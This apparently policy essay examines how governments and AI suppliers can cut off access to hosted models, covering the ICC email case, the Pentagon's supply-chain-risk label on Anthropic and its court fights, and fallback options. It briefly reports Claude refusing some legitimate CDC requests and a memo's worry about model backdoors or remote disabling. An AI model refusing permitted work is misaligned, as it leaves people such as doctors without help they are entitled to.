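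With a tested fallback, a cut-off might cost the bank only €8 million. The most it should concede to the threat then falls by four-fifths, to €2 million, although the power to cut off the bank hasn't changed.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why a few governments have far more of this power than others. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) and shut others out (the *chokepoint effect*). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT's data after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

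Hosted AI models fit this account well. A few American companies run most of the best models, are subject to US export law, and hold records of what customers ask. Companies also have power of their own. Weymouth (2025) argues in *Digital Disintegration* that international rules written to discipline states are poorly suited to dealing with corporate power, so governments are turning to sovereignty instead.

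### When threats drive customers away

A threat also gives customers a reason to prepare for the next one. If the bank's fallback costs €1 million a year and would save €32 million in a cut-off, it is worth buying if the annual chance of a cut-off exceeds about 3% (1 ÷ 32). Before June 2026 the bank might have put that chance at 1%. If the order to Anthropic raised its estimate to 5%, it should now buy the fallback. Banks that nobody has threatened can do the same calculation, so a government that cuts off one customer may lose leverage over hundreds of others.

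Threats to cut off supply often work years before the target can replace the supplier. In September 2010, amid reports that China was holding back rare earths, Japan released a Chinese fishing captain it had arrested. Japan then spent years developing other suppliers. It has reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, but China still has plenty of leverage.

A threat to cut off access is most effective when the deadline comes long before a substitute could be ready, the target can avoid the cut-off by complying, and other customers think the target's case is special. Customers are more likely to leave if a good substitute is available and the cut-off affects people who did nothing to cause it. The June order affected foreign customers who had broken no rules and had received no demands from the US government, so it gave them a reason to leave without winning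 any concessions.

Leverage from chips should last longer than leverage from models. A company can move to another hosted model in weeks, most of them spent on testing, but a country that wants its own equivalent of Nvidia may need a decade or more. Even so, the US government worries that buyers will switch to other chips. Reiners (2026) points out in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the Trump administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it thought restricting supply would give the market to Huawei.

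### The prosecutor's email

Europe's fear of a cut-off predates the June order. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court in The Hague issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, generally barring American companies from providing him with services. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

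Many Europeans took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It confirmed that the sanctioned official, the court's prosecutor, had lost access and said it had been in contact with the court throughout, but it didn't explain who had disconnected him. The two accounts are compatible, since the prosecutor could have lost his access without the whole court losing service.

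The distinction matters legally to Microsoft but is probably less reassuring to the International Criminal Court (ICC). Sanctions can name individuals, so a provider that promises to keep serving an institution may still have to cut off the institution's most important staff. Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge whom the US sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

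The sanctions don't seem to have gained the US much. In July 2025 ICC judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. The case is a clear example of a customer leaving, but it is weak evidence of how well a cut-off would work alone, because losing email was only a small part of the sanctions.

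### Allied reactions to the June order

The G7 leaders met a few days after the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic. Allies arrived unsettled, according to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The US and European governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. Commerce withdrew the order two weeks after the summit, so Reiners overstates the case in writing that American controls on these models have only tightened since the leaders met. But the allies still have no guarantee that Commerce won't issue another order.

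In late June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of critical minerals and other things the AI industry needs. France had objected until it received informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy US export controls, such as those on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. Reiners reports that Viola's main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and that he returned without it.

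The United Arab Emirates, whose chip supply also depends on American approval, wanted a say in the rules. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, said partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Even Britain, a US ally, temporarily lost some access when the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The administration has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, so the restriction would have weakened a safety check.

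In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) argued that the order undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI to the world. The EU publicly stressed digital sovereignty afterwards, which is some evidence that the order had the opposite of its desired effect on opinion. But 35 countries signed an American-backed declaration on AI that same month, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Governments evidently want both American AI and a way to stop depending on it. The amount of work their companies have moved to other models would be a better measure of substitution than speeches and signatures.

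### The argument over digital sovereignty

The US government opposed digital sovereignty before the June order. In February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in a signed cable to resist other countries' rules on data sovereignty and on keeping data within their borders, according to reports discussed in *How Trump’s Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (Görgen, 2026).

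Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the fullest case against national self-sufficiency in AI on 23 June. He argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that a country that builds its own complete set of AI technologies will stay a generation behind, spending heavily on small copies of last year's breakthroughs. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", which Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* summarises as the power to create new things within trusted coalitions such as Pax Silica.

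Helberg is probably right about the cost. *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) puts the revenue gap that European industrial policy would have to bridge at $2 trillion. According to the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), most EU governments have also worried about the lack of local alternatives and hesitated to discriminate against American companies.

His stated target is the United Nations' version of digital sovereignty, in which every country would have its own technology. Few European politicians want that. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires", but called for a smart strategy of cooperation in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill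 switch." Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also finds that governments mostly want to manage their dependence, because complete self-sufficiency is widely considered impractical.

Helberg's argument therefore doesn't answer the Europeans' main concern. A ministry doesn't need the world's best model to keep working during a cut-off. A model from the previous generation might be enough, provided nobody abroad can take it away.

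Reiners argues more convincingly that the fear of a kill switch is overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, in which officials used the only tool they had. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce Europe would have less self-destructive options than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving their customers.

This argument is persuasive for deliberate coercion of a whole continent. Cutting off every European customer would cost American companies a great deal of money and make European governments pay for substitutes. But a hospital that loses its model is no better off if the order was a mistake. If anything, an accidental cut-off is harder to plan for, since no dispute comes before it and the hospital can't end it by conceding something. The ICC case also shows that the US will deliberately cut off a small target, and it loses very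 little by doing so.

The EU has this power too. Its sanctions led Microsoft and SAP to cut off the Indian refiner Nayara, and India has as much reason to worry about depending on the EU as the EU has about depending on the United States. Reiners does not conclude that Europe should do nothing. He wants the US to guarantee access, and he criticises Helberg for ignoring why Europe is looking for alternatives.

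### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has a similar fear about a domestic supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans too.

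The Defense Secretary threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act against it, if it refused to provide Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They make more sense as leverage, because the department could hurt Anthropic by ending the relationship and could also try to stop Anthropic from ending it.

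Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

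Anthropic said it could not do what the memo feared, because once it hands a model over to the department or a contractor, it can't see the department's requests or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The deployed copy doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. Even the two bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see or stop violations by the department.

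Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that the government had offered no evidence against this account and had backed away from its claim about backdoors. On 27 August she set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that openly insisting on a contract term was not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

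Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review the second designation. The court ruled for the department on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a supplier's good intentions were irrelevant.

Anthropic told that court, too, that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The department therefore had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design", in the majority's words (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

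The courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic can't switch off a copy that the department already has, but it can withhold the next version or train it to refuse certain tasks. The department would then have to keep using an ageing model or find another supplier.

A model can also refuse requests that nobody meant it to refuse. For a doctor waiting for an answer, this has much the same effect as someone turning the model off. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

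Testing each new version would catch many such refusals, and Lin noted that the government hadn't explained why its tests wouldn't be enough. But no test can cover every situation a soldier might face. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's lack of trust in Anthropic might be sufficient justification, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

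This reasoning is too broad because it applies to any company that trains a model. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

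On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The government had also appealed against an order that Lin made in March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

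### What each protection covers

Customers and governments have several ways to reduce their dependence, and each protects against different kinds of cut-off.

| Protection | If the supplier decides to stop | If the supplier's government orders a cut-off | If new chips and updates stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU purchasing rules | Depends on the supplier chosen | Helps at the strictest levels | Little help |
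| Promise to contest orders | No help | May delay or overturn it | Little help |
| Locally operated cloud | Service can continue for a time | Service can continue for a time | No help |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own chips | Full protection for the current version | Full protection for the current version | No help |
| Guaranteed-access treaty | Helps only if it binds companies | Helps if the government honours it | Helps if it covers them |

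The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require sovereignty assessments for cloud services that public bodies buy, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. The Commission's existing framework for such assessments has 48 criteria, including ones on legal control, data, operations and supply chains. Virkkunen has acknowledged that American companies would struggle to reach some of the highest levels because of their obligations under US law, according to the commentary *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin and Edelman, 2026).

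The Act would keep the most sensitive government work away from suppliers that a foreign government can command. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve it. It is also mainly a purchasing rule for the public sector, so a private bank could go on depending entirely on an American model. A European cloud that passed every legal test might still run on Nvidia's chips, and the EU can't make the US license more of them.

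To reassure European customers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2025 that the company would use every available legal avenue to challenge a government order to suspend its European cloud operations. Microsoft has since put this commitment into binding contracts with European governments and the European Commission. If it lost in court, European partners could take over the operations using backup copies of its code held in Switzerland.

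This promise is more useful than a general statement of goodwill, because a government could sue if Microsoft complied with an order without contesting it. But going to court doesn't normally suspend an order. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause Anthropic's supply-chain designation, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and the designation was still in force when Anthropic lost five months later. The ninety minutes Anthropic had in June would hardly be enough time to find a judge. A promise about Microsoft's cloud operations also probably wouldn't help one sanctioned official, such as Khan, and it doesn't stop Microsoft from suspending a customer for its own reasons.

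### Local clouds and downloaded models

A European company can run American cloud software in its own data centres. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology this way. In April 2026, a consortium using S3NS's services won one of four European Commission cloud contracts, together worth up to €180 million. The other three winners, which relied on European technology, received a higher sovereignty rating.

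With this arrangement, Google has no customer accounts to suspend, and the US government would have to persuade or pressure a French company instead of ordering an American one. The service could probably continue for months after Google stopped cooperating, but without security updates it would become steadily easier to attack. Lawfare published a criticism of the "sovereign" clouds that Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer under their own names, calling them disingenuous. That criticism applies less to S3NS, because Thales controls it.

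A local cloud also doesn't provide a model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the chips, leading models and cloud technology used in "sovereign" AI systems are still American or under American control, even when a domestic company runs the data centre. If a Paris data centre only passes requests on to Claude, its customers lose access when Claude's other users do.

Open-weight models solve that problem, because customers can download and run their own copies. A ministry or a large hospital could afford the hardware for a basic fallback. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 chips and would fit on two eight-chip servers. Serving a whole country would take far more chips.

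A customer that chooses an open-weight model gives up little performance. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A bank could process loans well with a model that is three months behind. A security team would find a six-month gap more worrying if its attackers had the newest model.

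A European customer that downloads Kimi replaces a dependence on the US with a weaker one on China. Kimi's developer can't switch off the downloaded copy, but if it stopped publishing new versions, the copy would fall further behind every month. The appeals court saw the same problem with a version of Claude that is no longer updated. The customer would also have to check Kimi for hidden weaknesses and maintain its own safeguards. Reiners thinks Chinese models may still be irresistible to Europeans because they are cheap and perform about as well as American ones.

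Owning the servers has limits too. If the US refused to license more chips, a European hospital would keep its existing service but struggle to expand it.

### A guarantee of access

Countries that rely on foreign suppliers for chips, updates and new models can protect that continuing supply only through an agreement with the supplier's government. That is why Viola asked for a guarantee and why Reiners thinks the US should offer one. Such a guarantee would also matter to poorer countries. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* argues that countries such as India need assured access to AI while managing the risks of foreign dependence. A scheme limited to the G7's trusted partners would not help most poorer countries.

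The US would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. A treaty could still make the exception harder to misuse, for example by requiring the US to state its reasons to the other government and to exempt named hospitals and public services. The restriction could also expire after, say, 14 days unless a joint committee voted to extend it. This would be a snapback clause in reverse, with access returning if nobody acted. But Europe could then end the restriction by refusing to vote, even if the danger were real, so the US would want an independent evaluator to have the deciding vote.

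A treaty between governments wouldn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to keep serving a customer that hadn't paid, or to keep an unprofitable model running. Customers would still need the contract terms that large buyers negotiate. The US could also leave the treaty, as it left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

Europe could give the US more to lose by leaving an agreement. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and those machines need regular servicing. An agreement could link access to American models with continued supplies from ASML, so that each side had something the other couldn't quickly replace. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would be caught in the dispute if either side carried out its threat. The informal assurance that France obtained over ASML's exports leaves this option open, although the US hasn't offered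 anything in return.
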